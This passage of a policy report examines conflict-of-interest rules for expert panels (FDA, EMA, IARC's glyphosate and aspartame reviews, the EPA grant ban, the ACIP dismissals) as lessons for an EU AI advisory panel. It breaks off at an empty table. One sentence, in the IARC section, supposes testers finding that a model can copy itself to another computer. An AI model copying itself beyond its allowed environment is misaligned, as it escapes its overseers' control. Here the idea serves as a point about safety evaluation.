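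An analysis that the FDA commissioned made the opposite argument. According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*, it concluded that committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and might be unfeasible for some subjects. The European drug companies' federation made a similar point about the EMA's new policy, warning in Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* that strict interpretations could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised. Neither the FDA nor the companies were neutral, because the FDA had its own waivers to defend and the companies employ many of the experts in question.

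Supporters of waivers can still point to real losses from excluding experts with conflicts. In 2005 an FDA committee considered the diabetes drug muraglitazar, which raised concerns about harm to the heart. The committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest, so it met without one and backed the drug. A few weeks later, outside cardiologists published an analysis that found more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken muraglitazar, and the maker eventually abandoned it.

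Nobody can know whether having a cardiologist at the meeting would have changed the vote. But the FDA can appoint temporary members for a single meeting, so the mistake was to exclude one cardiologist without appointing another. An AI panel that excludes its only specialist in a subject, such as biological weapons, should have to name a substitute before discussing that subject.

### Is the pool really too small?

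The FDA grants few conflict-of-interest waivers, which suggests that unconflicted experts are not especially scarce. According to GAO, 17 drug committees that did not specialise in opioids held 107 meetings and sent 2,566 invitations between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024. Conflicts led to 123 recusals, or about 5% of invitations, and the FDA granted 51 waivers, or 2%.

The cancer drugs committee is the best comparison for AI, since companies pay for much of the research in that field. It had the most recusals (57) and the most waivers (24), but it invited 673 people to 26 meetings. It averaged less than one waiver per meeting, with about 26 people invited to each.

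These figures leave out experts whom staff never invited because of a known conflict, and they don't measure whether the people who served were as good as those who stayed away. But they show that a regulator can fill committees in a heavily commercial field with few formal exceptions. Even under the looser rules of 2001 to 2004, 7 of the 16 committees that Lurie's team studied kept conflicts to at most 20% of attendances.

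An older National Academies report suggests that a broad definition of conflict can make the pool of experts look smaller than it is. It found that the FDA's rules treated so many relationships as disqualifying that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched". If a university's investments count as a professor's conflict, almost every professor has one. Organisers who adopt a broad definition will soon run short of people, and may then waive serious conflicts along with trivial ones. A grid that excludes people only for jobs, shares and consulting leaves a much larger pool.

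Panel seats can be empty for reasons other than overly strict rules. In Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*, public interest groups complained that many consumer seats were vacant or held by people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups. A consumer seat doesn't require rare expertise, so slow recruitment is a likelier cause of those vacancies than a lack of eligible people. Seats can also be emptied for political reasons, as when the US health secretary dismissed all the government's vaccine advisers in 2025.

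FDA (2026) announced a nationwide recruitment drive for its committees in September. Ideally, an agency would recruit widely before concluding that no one without a conflict is available. The UN's AI panel drew about 65 applications for each seat, and the Commission found 60 experts for its own panel, none of them current company staff.

ICCL told the Commission that it would have no difficulty assembling an excellent and impartial panel. The same letter quotes a senior American official who called truly neutral academic experts "increasingly rare". Both can be true if the organiser looks beyond the best-known laboratories. Independent experts are scarce for narrower questions, such as how a developer trained an unreleased model, which only its own staff may know. The panel then has reason to question those staff, but it doesn't need to give them a vote.

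### What European courts require

EU courts can annul a regulatory decision because an expert with a conflict of interest took part. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence developed by the French company D&A Pharma. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had consulted an expert who had an interest in a rival product, which its rules at the time allowed. D&A Pharma did not have to prove that the expert was biased. It was enough that the procedure lacked sufficient guarantees to rule out any legitimate doubt about impartiality.

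The Court of Justice has also limited how far a conflict of interest extends within an institution. In 2020 a lower EU court annulled the refusal of a cancer drug, Aplidin, because it objected to experts employed by a university hospital, which it treated as a drug company because the hospital had a cell therapy centre. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2023. Similarly, under the EMA's revised policy, a hospital or university unit that makes medicines may count as a company, but the rest of the institution does not. By analogy, one professor's AI start-up would not disqualify everyone at her university.

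The EMA cites both cases as reasons for its new rules. Members of its expert groups who currently advise a company on one medicine, or run its trial, must now stay out of discussions of other medicines for the same condition. If that work ended within the past three years, the restriction covers only the medicine they worked on. Someone who stopped advising a rival last month could apparently still take part, so the EMA may face the same challenge again.

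These rulings matter for the EU's AI panel even though it only advises. The experts on Hopveus also only gave advice, to an EMA committee that advises the Commission, and the court still annulled the refusal. As ICCL warned, a developer facing a fine or a restriction on its model after a qualified alert would have good reason to search the panel's declarations for conflicts of interest. If it won in court, the Commission might have to start again, perhaps after the developer had replaced the model.

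The Commission should therefore check panel members' ties to a developer's rivals as carefully as their ties to the developer. In medicine, a rival is a company that makes a drug for the same condition. The large general-purpose models all compete with one another, so a current consultancy with any major developer would raise the same doubt about an alert on any other developer's model. The Commission's ban on contracts with AI providers already covers this, as long as members don't sign new ones. The Commission would need a separate rule for members who own shares in a rival or whose laboratories depend on a rival's computing.

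Applying that rule when appointing members would be safer than applying it when they vote, because a recusal may count as a vote against an alert. If 20 of 60 members were recused because of ties to a competitor, an alert could still need 31 votes from the remaining 40.

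## Hearing experts with industry ties without giving them a vote

A panel can question experts whose industry ties disqualify them from membership. IARC, WHO's cancer agency, has had a formal arrangement for this since the early 2000s, when critics accused it of letting industry consultants judge their clients' chemicals. Companies have since attacked the arrangement for keeping their scientists out.

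### What an IARC classification means

IARC publishes the *Monographs*, reviews of whether a chemical, job, infection or habit can cause cancer. A working group of outside scientists writes each volume at a meeting in Lyon that lasts about eight days. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) describes how the group rates the evidence from human and animal studies separately, considers how the substance acts in the body, and then chooses a category: Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). Members aim for consensus. If they have to vote, the volume sets out the competing positions.

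The categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Plutonium and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing, although plutonium is much more dangerous. Toxicologists call the ability to cause cancer under some circumstances a *hazard*, and the amount of cancer to expect from a given exposure a *risk*. IARC identifies hazards and leaves risk assessment to other bodies, including committees that WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

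Critics say that a hazard finding tells the public very little. Quillette (2026), reviewing a recent attack on IARC, objected that a substance can be classed as a hazard because of effects in animals at implausibly high doses. In a briefing note for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) argued that identifying a hazard is a necessary first step in estimating risk, and that studies of people exposed in daily life are central to its work. It also answered the joke that everything causes cancer by noting that of 1,003 evaluations, 502 had ended in Group 3 (not classifiable) and only 120 in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans). IARC picks substances already under suspicion, so neither figure describes chemicals in general.

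The confusion was partly IARC's fault, because until 2019 the full title of the *Monographs* referred to carcinogenic "risks". AI panels could easily create the same confusion. If testers show that a model can copy itself to another computer when told to, they have found a hazard, but they still don't know how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### The complaints of 2002

In 2002 Lorenzo Tomatis and James Huff, who had both helped to build the *Monographs*, said that IARC had grown too close to industry. Tomatis had been the agency's director from 1982 to 1993, and Huff had run the programme in the late 1970s. *Hazards*, a British magazine on workplace safety, reported their charges alongside a protest by international trade unions.

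Huff had counted the people at the meetings for volumes 62 to 80. He judged 83 to be aligned with industry and 76 with public health, and could not classify another 99. Among observers, 69% were aligned with industry and 12% with public health. The magazine also reported that IARC had moved 38 chemicals to a higher category and none to a lower one in Tomatis's time, but had raised eight and lowered twelve under the programme's next chief.

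These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Huff classified people's alignments himself, and the people he couldn't classify outnumbered either group. Downgrades can also have scientific reasons. By the 1990s researchers had found that some tumours in rats arise through processes that don't operate in people, and IARC downgraded the sweetener saccharin in 1999 for that reason.

IARC's handling of styrene, an ingredient of plastics, was harder to defend. Jennifer Sass, a toxicologist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, discovered that IARC had invited two paid consultants for a styrene industry group to serve as full voting members and had asked one of them to write the review of existing research. After she complained, both withdrew from voting, and the working group left styrene's category unchanged. Sass said no one would ever know what would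 have happened without the complaint.

An advisory group defended the agency in February 2003. Its report, IARC (2003), accepted that for industrial chemicals it could be hard to find experts without real or perceived interests, but called the existing safeguards "adequate to the task". One member, Vincent Cogliano, then at the US Environmental Protection Agency, soon took charge of the *Monographs*, and by 2004 he was describing a new set of safeguards.

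### Who may do what at an IARC meeting

When the best expert has a conflict of interest, IARC's staff first look for a comparable expert without one. If nobody else has the knowledge, they can offer the person the role of invited specialist. Health agencies may send representatives, and companies and campaign groups may send observers. The table follows Cogliano and colleagues' 2004 account.

| Task | Member | Invited specialist | Health agency representative | Observer |
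|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair the meeting or a subgroup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Draft the section on how people are exposed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Draft the review of the cancer evidence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comment on drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speak in discussions | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the chair allows it |
| Discuss the final category | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vote, if there is a vote | Yes | No | No | No |

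IARC lets invited specialists write about exposure to a substance but not about whether it causes cancer. An industry chemist, for example, may know better than anyone how workers handle the substance. IARC publishes the specialists' conflicts with the volume. Cogliano argues that the role also protects their reputations, because everyone knows they are there as a resource and not to steer the result.

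Organisers are also supposed to identify the pivotal questions before they choose members, since a question can create a conflict that isn't apparent from the name of the substance. If a group must decide whether a type of rat tumour matters for people, its answer will affect every other chemical that causes such tumours, so a consultant on one of those chemicals has a stake too. An AI panel that rules on whether a particular test is valid would set the same kind of precedent for models it isn't discussing.

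IARC's ban on lobbying has become very detailed. Under its current guidelines, last updated in March 2026, observers may not contact participants before, during or after the meeting, offer them meals or drinks, or sit with the experts, even at lunch. They may not record the meeting, post about it until IARC lifts the press embargo, or speak once the group starts to decide on a category. IARC can expel anyone who breaks the rules and bar their organisation from future meetings.

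Cogliano lists ways interested parties have tried to get round the rules: rushing out a reanalysis to counter an unwelcome study, paying for a special conference or journal supplement just before a meeting, and disguising fees as travel expenses. Some organisations sent staff to Lyon to follow a meeting from outside and pass messages through an observer or an invited specialist. A deadline for evidence would stop a developer from publishing its own reanalysis of a damaging test a week before an AI panel meets, which a ban on lobbying panel members would not.

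### Glyphosate and Christopher Portier

In March 2015 a working group unanimously placed glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. It found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system), stronger evidence in animals, and strong evidence of damage to DNA. Thousands of people with lymphoma sued Monsanto, and by 2017 the company's lawyers were questioning some of the participants under oath, which no panel organiser has the power to do. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, agreed two years later to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle claims.

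Monsanto's lawyers targeted Christopher Portier more than any other IARC expert. He was a biostatistician who had spent his career in US government science, and when IARC invited him, he worked two days a week for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. IARC treated the job as an apparent conflict, made him an invited specialist, and disclosed the job on its website two months before the meeting. The fund told Fox News that it does not work on pesticides, so IARC was applying its rule strictly.

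Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which saw Portier's contract, reported that a Louisiana law firm sent him a draft on 29 March 2015, 19 days after the meeting ended. He signed in early April, took a $5,000 retainer and charged $450 an hour. By his own account he billed less than $2,000 in 2015 and less than $12,000 in 2016. He did most of the work in 2017, including a 250-page expert report that took 239 hours and cost about $108,000. Monsanto's lawyers put the total at about $160,000 by June 2017.

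Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the US House science committee, alleged that Portier had been working with the same firm for months before the meeting. Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, quoted Smith's letter, which relied on Portier's sworn testimony. Portier told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had made a mistake in that testimony and that his contracts with the firm began only after the meeting. At a 2018 trial, a lawyer asked him about earlier conversations with a firm about mobile phones, which the lawyer described as unrelated to glyphosate. Portier replied that he had had no contract and answered questions from people who called him, according to a transcript published by Wisner Baum (2018), a law firm that represents people suing Monsanto.

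Portier was also slow to disclose the contract. He did not mention it at a hearing in the German parliament in September 2015, or in an open letter on glyphosate that he and 96 other scientists sent to the EU's health commissioner that November. He told Commission officials a few days later and declared it in a journal in March 2016. Corporate Europe Observatory agreed that he should have disclosed it sooner, but called most of the accusations false. The group acknowledged that Portier had helped with its own work.

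IARC's director, Wild (2018), told the committee that the agency knew of no contract at the time of the meeting. He added that neither the 16 members nor Monsanto's observer had reported any attempt by Portier at undue influence. Portier read the drafts and spoke, so he could have persuaded people, but he wrote none of the cancer review and had no part in the decision. Monsanto would have had a much stronger complaint if IARC had made him a member, as it did the styrene consultants.

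One gap in the arrangement was that the limits on Portier applied to the evaluation but not to the choice of subject. In April 2014 he had chaired the advisory group that recommended priorities for the *Monographs*, and glyphosate was on its list. Wild pointed out that the group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 substances, from which IARC's staff picked five for the meeting. This is a fair answer in this case, but an AI panel's agenda might have only six items, and the chair of the group that writes it would have real power over what the panel considers.

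The other gap was the period after the meeting. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended the agency's ban on paid work before publication, but the ban came too late for this case. It also names only working group members, so as worded it would not have covered an invited specialist like Portier. An AI panel should apply the ban to everyone who sees the drafts.

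### Aaron Blair and the unpublished results

Aaron Blair, an epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired the 2015 meeting. He had also helped lead the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina since the 1990s. In June 2017, the Reuters story *Cancer agency left in the dark over glyphosate evidence* (Kelland, 2017) reported that Blair had known of newer, unpublished results from the study that found no link between glyphosate and cancer. He did not tell the group. According to a reprint of the story in Food Quality & Safety, Blair acknowledged in court documents that the data would have changed IARC's analysis.

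IARC (2017) replied that its rules admit only research that is published or accepted for publication, and that nobody had told its staff about the newer results. Blair defended the rule in an interview with another reporter, asking what would happen if everyone on the group "whispered things they knew but weren't published" (quoted in EpiMonitor's *New Controversy Swirls Around IARC's Categorization Of Herbicide Glyphosate As "Probably Carcinogenic"*). He also testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers had shown him had changed his opinion. Both of his answers could be honest, since a new result can change one calculation without changing an expert's overall view.

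The IARC group weighed the study's earlier published results, which showed no link with lymphoma, against other studies that did find one. If the newer data had led the group to move the human evidence from "limited" to "inadequate", IARC's rules would have put glyphosate in Group 2B by default, though strong evidence about mechanisms could have brought it back up to 2A.

The newer analysis appeared in November 2017 and again found no link with lymphoma. The most heavily exposed people had a higher rate of one kind of leukaemia, but the difference could have been due to chance. In his letter, Wild called this "increased leukemia risk", which was too strong. *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, stressed that none of the increases was statistically significant and asked IARC to explain more fully why it went ahead without the data.

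IARC's rule on published evidence is sound, because outsiders can't check a result that one member remembers. But Blair could have told the staff that an update existed, and the staff could then have asked the researchers to publish it or postponed the glyphosate review for a year. The problem would be worse on an AI panel, where members often know of unpublished tests through work for developers. The panel could ask members to report that such results exist, even if a contract forbids them to say more. It could then give the owner of the results a deadline to publish and note any refusal in its report.

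### Monsanto's campaign

An internal Monsanto plan, written the month before the meeting, included orchestrating an outcry over IARC's decision. An outcry followed, including a *Forbes* article attacking IARC, which *Forbes* removed after *The New York Times* revealed that Monsanto had drafted it. House Science Committee Democrats (2018) described how a retired professor who had received Monsanto grants helped organise letters to scientific journals at the company's request.

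Gillam (2017), writing for the campaign group US Right to Know, said in a 2019 update that Monsanto had given Kelland the documents for the Reuters story on Blair, along with slides of points the company wanted covered. Robert Tarone, one of the two outside experts Reuters asked to read the drafts, had also taken payment for a consultation with a Monsanto lawyer, according to IARC. IARC made no such objection to the other expert, the British statistician David Spiegelhalter, who interpreted the results as Tarone did.

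Sources with an interest often give reporters true documents, and the facts in the story were largely right. The campaign matters to anyone running a panel because it worked through people who looked independent. IARC could use its rules to keep Monsanto's employees from writing its evaluation, but not to show readers who had drafted a magazine article.

Reuters reported in October 2017 that someone had edited findings favourable to glyphosate out of an early draft of IARC's assessment. IARC (2017) rejected this, saying the changes came from the working group's deliberations. It later said that most of them concerned a review article with a Monsanto co-author that the group thought gave too little detail to check. This account is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because IARC keeps its drafts confidential to protect members from pressure. A panel could keep its drafts private and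 still publish a short list of the major studies it discounted, with reasons.

The argument over Monsanto's influence on the literature continues. In November 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, citing possible ghostwriting by Monsanto staff, undisclosed conflicts of interest and the omission of some unpublished studies. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues demanded that the journal reinstate the review. The 66 signatories, who include current and former staff of Dow and the consultancy Exponent, argue that the editor identified no scientific error and that an earlier inquiry by New York Medical College found no support for the ghostwriting claim. They also allege undisclosed interests on the other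 side, objecting that two researchers whose work preceded the retraction had funding from a foundation linked to campaigns against industry.

### The pesticide meeting of 2016

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) advises governments on how much pesticide can safely remain in food. In May 2016, 14 months after IARC's decision, it concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

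Within days, *The Guardian* reported that its chair, the toxicologist Alan Boobis, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which gets much of its money from food and chemical companies. The co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of an ILSI affiliate. In 2012, ILSI received $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from CropLife International, the pesticide makers' trade body. Boobis said his ILSI positions were unpaid.

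IARC had limited Portier's role because of his part-time job with a group that did not work on pesticides. JMPR let Boobis serve as chairman while he held office at an institute that pesticide makers fund. Both bodies operate under WHO, which lets its staff judge which declared interests are significant, so both decisions may have followed the rules. Based on the reported facts, IARC would probably have admitted Boobis as a specialist rather than as chairman.

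Differences in the questions the two bodies answered don't fully explain why their conclusions differed. Wild and WHO officials have correctly pointed out that a chemical can be capable of causing cancer and still pose little risk in the amounts that people eat. But in November 2015 the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, had also considered the *hazard*, which was IARC's question, and found glyphosate unlikely to be carcinogenic.

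Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the evidence each body used. IARC used only public research, whereas JMPR and national regulators also read confidential studies submitted by manufacturers. *Glyphosate Use, Toxicity and Occurrence in Food*, a review, also points to differences in which studies the agencies included and how they interpreted ambiguous results. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the tests for DNA damage that IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on. The EPA used mostly unpublished company tests, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC used mostly published tests, 70% of which found some. Benbrook has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but others can repeat his count. Some of the gap may arise because IARC gave more weight to tests of complete weedkillers, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate.

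Neither set of tests is neutral. Journals prefer striking results, and a manufacturer has little reason to commission a test likely to embarrass it.

Members' industry ties are the hardest factor to assess. Borgert and colleagues list regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan that reached conclusions similar to JMPR's. Boobis did not chair those reviews, so his post can't explain the pattern. But the regulators drew on many of the same company studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Members with industry connections may have been readier to trust industry data, but nobody can separate that from professional habit, because regulators spend their careers reading such studies while academics mostly read journals. Even if the ties changed no conclusions, they gave JMPR's critics a reason to dismiss it.

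### Aspartame

After the split over glyphosate, IARC's governing council called in May 2017 for a standard procedure to coordinate hazard findings with WHO's risk assessments. In July 2023, IARC and the joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives announced their conclusions on the sweetener aspartame on the same day. IARC put it in Group 2B, based on limited evidence. The joint committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which for a 70-kilogram adult is 2,800 milligrams, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day, depending on the brand. Readers of both announcements learned that the evidence of a hazard was weak and that ordinary consumption was within the limit. With glyphosate, the public had waited more than a year after the hazard finding for the risk assessment.

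Critics still questioned the impartiality of both panels. US Right to Know reported that at least six of the 13 experts on the food additives committee had ties to ILSI, which says that it doesn't lobby. In June 2025, Landrigan, Straif and colleagues criticised IARC's panel as too lenient in *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies*. They noted that the panel had accepted that aspartame caused tumours in mice and rats but had called the animal evidence only "limited". They suggested that "factors other than dispassionate scientific evaluation" might have guided the panel, but did not identify any.

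The group had objected, among other things, that the researchers had not allowed for litter effects. Animals from one litter resemble each other, so counting them as unrelated makes a result look more certain than it is. The critics replied that the rat lifetime study used only one male and one female from each litter in each dose group. A minority of the working group had also thought the flaws did not change the overall picture. This looks like an ordinary scientific disagreement that the published volume could have explained better.

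The critics disclosed in their opening sentence that they were advisers to the Ramazzini Institute, the Italian laboratory that ran the experiments. One of them, Kurt Straif, headed the *Monographs* programme at the time of the glyphosate meeting, when companies accused it of the opposite bias.

### Should industry scientists be more than observers?

Industry's standing complaint is that IARC lets industry scientists watch its deliberations but not take part. The Genetic Literacy Project (2021), an American website that defends crop biotechnology, wrote that the agency had "excluded qualified industry scientists from its deliberations" and had produced poorly supported findings as a result. In May 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, published a long critique by the lawyer Nathan Schachtman (2026), with a chapter on what he calls IARC's "gatekeeping" of conflicts of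 interest. In its summary, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says that IARC's classifications feed mass lawsuits, and it repeats Schachtman's word for this, "tortogenesis".

Part of the complaint is that a group without company toxicologists, who know their products, may misread a study that they could have explained. The best reply comes from Tom Sorahan, an epidemiologist who observed the 2015 meeting for Monsanto. Four days after it ended, he told the company that the chairs and experts had been friendly and "prepared to respond to all comments I made", and that in his opinion the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines. Monsanto had someone in the room who could correct mistakes, but it had no vote on its own product. IARC also denied a vote to Portier because of his ties to an environmental group.

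The critics had a better case on the other part, which is about evidence. A company's unpublished studies may be good, and until 2019 IARC had no clear way to find them. Its advisory group then recommended searching for relevant unpublished studies of pesticides and drugs, and letting regulators, or companies acting through them, make such studies public by a deadline. IARC can use a study only if there is enough public detail to judge its quality and to see whether the company selected it from a larger set. This rightly makes companies responsible for publishing the data they want a panel to count.

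Observers can help a panel, but industry can be overrepresented among them. Companies can afford to send someone to Lyon for eight days and most charities and unions can't, which is one reason Huff found so many industry observers. Cogliano and colleagues admitted in 2004 that getting a wider range of observers was a challenge. An AI panel could pay the travel costs of observers from groups with little money and limit each interest to the same number of places.

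### Oxford's proposal for the UN panel

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN's AI panel, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a three-layer structure that would involve industry without letting it run the assessment (*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025).

An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. People who currently work in industry or government, or earn significant consulting income from either, could not join, but former employees could. Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts would provide the committee with evidence, and each could include at most three people with ties to industry or civil society. Separate councils for industry and civil society would meet with the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts.

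The proposal is stricter than the UN's eventual rules for the committee that writes the report, and looser than IARC's rules for working groups. It would have kept the five UN members with posts at large companies off that committee. But in a working group of 15, the three experts with ties would be full members. They could draft text, and because the groups decide by consensus, any one of them could hold up a finding. IARC's specialists can do neither. In a subgroup of five on, say, security testing, the three could be the majority.

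The limit of three covers industry and civil society together, so each seat given to a campaigner leaves one fewer for industry, and vice versa. This treats the two kinds of tie alike, as IARC did with Portier, but it could produce a working group with three employees of AI developers and no campaigners. An organiser who adopts the cap should set a separate limit for each group.

The industry council is the more useful idea. Morse and colleagues want it to include large developers, smaller firms and companies that merely use AI, and they expect companies to share more if the meetings are regular. The council could add footnotes to the annual report only if its members agreed unanimously. That rule would stop one developer from using the report to answer criticism of its own model, but not stop the companies from jointly objecting to a finding they all dislike, such as a need for compulsory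 testing. Readers could at least see that the objection came from the companies. If a scientist employed by one of them made the same objection inside a working group, readers would see it as the group's own doubt.

An AI panel could add IARC's invited specialist to this design and drop the three tied members. Developers' staff would explain how they trained or tested a model and could draft its factual description, while members without ties wrote the assessment. Two changes to IARC's practice seem necessary. First, IARC lets every participant read all the drafts, which matters little when the subject is a chemical that has been on sale for forty years. A specialist from one AI developer might learn about weaknesses in a rival's unreleased model, so the panel should invite each company's staff only to the session on its own systems. Second, IARC relies on published studies, but a developer's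 engineer may be the only source for what she tells the panel. The panel should ask the company to confirm her account in writing and let the panel publish the statement, and the assessment shouldn't rely on her account if the company refuses.

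## Protecting conflict rules from political misuse

A minister who appoints a panel and decides which interests disqualify its members can use a conflict rule to remove people who are likely to give unwelcome advice. Their successors may then reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, while the minister says that the panel has become more independent. By contrast, members of Congress who disliked IARC's finding on glyphosate could attack the scientists behind it but couldn't replace them. Critics say that the US government has misused conflict rules in this way twice in the past decade, at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2017 and at its main vaccine committee in 2025. Courts ruled against the government both times, though on narrower grounds.

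### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

On 31 October 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt announced that nobody holding one of the agency's research grants could sit on any of its 22 advisory committees. The directive also excluded anyone who would "otherwise reap substantial direct benefits from an EPA grant".

Pruitt said he wanted advice independent of the agency. According to the Washington Examiner's *Scott Pruitt bars EPA grant recipients from serving on advisory boards*, he told reporters that members of the three main boards had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years. Industry had long complained about this. The law firm Jackson Kelly's commentary *Courts Reject Challenges to Directive Prohibiting EPA Grant Recipients* describes companies' view that the previous administration had filled review panels with academics who were "heavily funded by and beholden to the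 EPA".

The concern was reasonable. A laboratory that depends on one funder has an institutional interest, whether the funder is a company or a government, and its scientists might hesitate to tell the agency that its evidence is weak. But the $77 million is less striking than it sounds, because research grants mostly pay for university staff and equipment.

The directive's main flaw was that it did not bar employees or paid consultants of companies that the EPA regulates, although their interest in a weak rule is more direct. It also exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received EPA grants, so a toxicologist at a state agency with EPA money could serve, but a university toxicologist with the same kind of grant could not.

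Some EPA advisers lost their seats and others gave up their grants to stay, according to Harvard Law School's *Courts strike down EPA advisory committee directive* (2020). Robyn Wilson, a risk scientist at Ohio State University, lost her place on the Science Advisory Board, which reviews the research behind the agency's rules. She and two other scientists joined Physicians for Social Responsibility's lawsuit, according to its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Injunctive Relief, and Vacatur* (2018).

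The EPA published new rosters within days. The rosters gave more weight to industry and state governments and less to university researchers, according to a report republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Michael Honeycutt, a toxicologist at Texas's environmental agency, became chair of the Science Advisory Board. Tony Cox, a consultant whose clients had included the American Petroleum Institute, became chair of the committee on air pollution. E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels* (2018) reported that people with industry ties had filled some of the academics' seats and that the agency had enforced the ban unevenly across its committees.

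The checks on new members also got worse. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found that the agency had skipped its staff's assessments of candidates for two committees. Courthouse News reported from a congressional hearing that ethics forms were often incomplete, and that 17 of the 74 GAO reviewed had no signature. At the same hearing Ralph Norman, a Republican, pointed out that academics had once made up 80% of the Science Advisory Board. That is a fair point about balance, but the EPA could have addressed it by appointing more people from other backgrounds as seats became free.

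The air pollution committee shows how much membership can matter. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists on fine particles that had been assisting the committee. The following year most of the committee's members advised keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Twenty of the dismissed specialists met on their own, reviewed much the same research, and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The EPA kept the limit at 12 in 2020, then lowered it to 9 in 2024 under a different president. The grant ban was not the reason for disbanding the specialists, so it doesn't fully explain why the two groups gave different advice.

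### How the courts ruled on the EPA directive

Judges in Washington and Massachusetts at first rejected challenges to the EPA's ban. In February 2020 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the agency in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council. She wrote that it "had failed to articulate any reason for changing its longstanding practice", according to The Hill's *Court says EPA erred in blocking agency grantees from serving*. In March an appeals court revived the Massachusetts case, finding that agency heads must at least consider whether new limits on membership could give special interests too much influence. In April Cote (2020) struck down the ban and told the EPA to return to its earlier standards. An appeals court in Washington also ruled against the agency that month, noting that the EPA had not considered whether the ban would exclude the scientists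 best qualified to advise it.

The EPA did not appeal Cote's decision, but it left open the possibility of new rules on grant holders (EPA, 2020). According to Science (2020), the retreat was likely to have little immediate effect because the administrator could still choose whom to appoint. By then the ban had been in force for almost two and a half years.

The courts objected to the lack of an explanation for the ban and left open whether a government grant can create a conflict of interest, so a better-argued ban might have survived. The dispute also set a pattern of new administrations dismissing advisers. In 2021 the next administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the air pollution committee, saying he wanted to restore scientific integrity. The second Trump administration dismissed the members of both again in January 2025.

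### Kennedy's case against the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Federal law ties insurance cover to its recommendations, so its votes affect what patients pay. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members.

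Kennedy gave his reasons in *The Wall Street Journal*, writing that the public had lost trust in health agencies and that people who blamed misinformation were ignoring decades of conflicts of interest. He argued that the committee had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He cited a House of Representatives investigation from 2000, which found that the CDC had given every member a waiver. Four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield in 1997 had ties to companies developing competing vaccines, and Rotashield was later withdrawn because of severe side effects. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97% of conflict-of-interest forms.

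Kennedy thought that most of the members probably meant to serve the public, and he did not call them corrupt. He blamed a system of incentives that he said enforced a "narrow pro-industry orthodoxy". He argued that only a "clean sweep" would restore confidence, and said the new members would not work directly for vaccine makers.

He also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts, which was that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. The health department added in its announcement (HHS, 2025) that the previous administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024, and accused it of trying to "lock in public health ideology".

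Some of the history is right, including the ties of members who voted on Rotashield. But the claim that ACIP had never recommended against a vaccine is wrong. It withdrew its recommendation for Rotashield in 1999 and advised against a nasal flu vaccine in 2016. The 97% figure is also misleading. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025) traced it to an audit of forms that advisers to all of the CDC's committees submitted in 2007, and an omission on a form is not the same as a conflict of interest.

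### How common conflicts had become

The CDC published a database of ACIP members' declared interests in March 2025, three months before the dismissals. In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) used it to calculate the share of voting members with a reported conflict at 99 meetings. Kanter and Lurie had each led one of the earlier studies of FDA votes.

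| Share of voting members at an average meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
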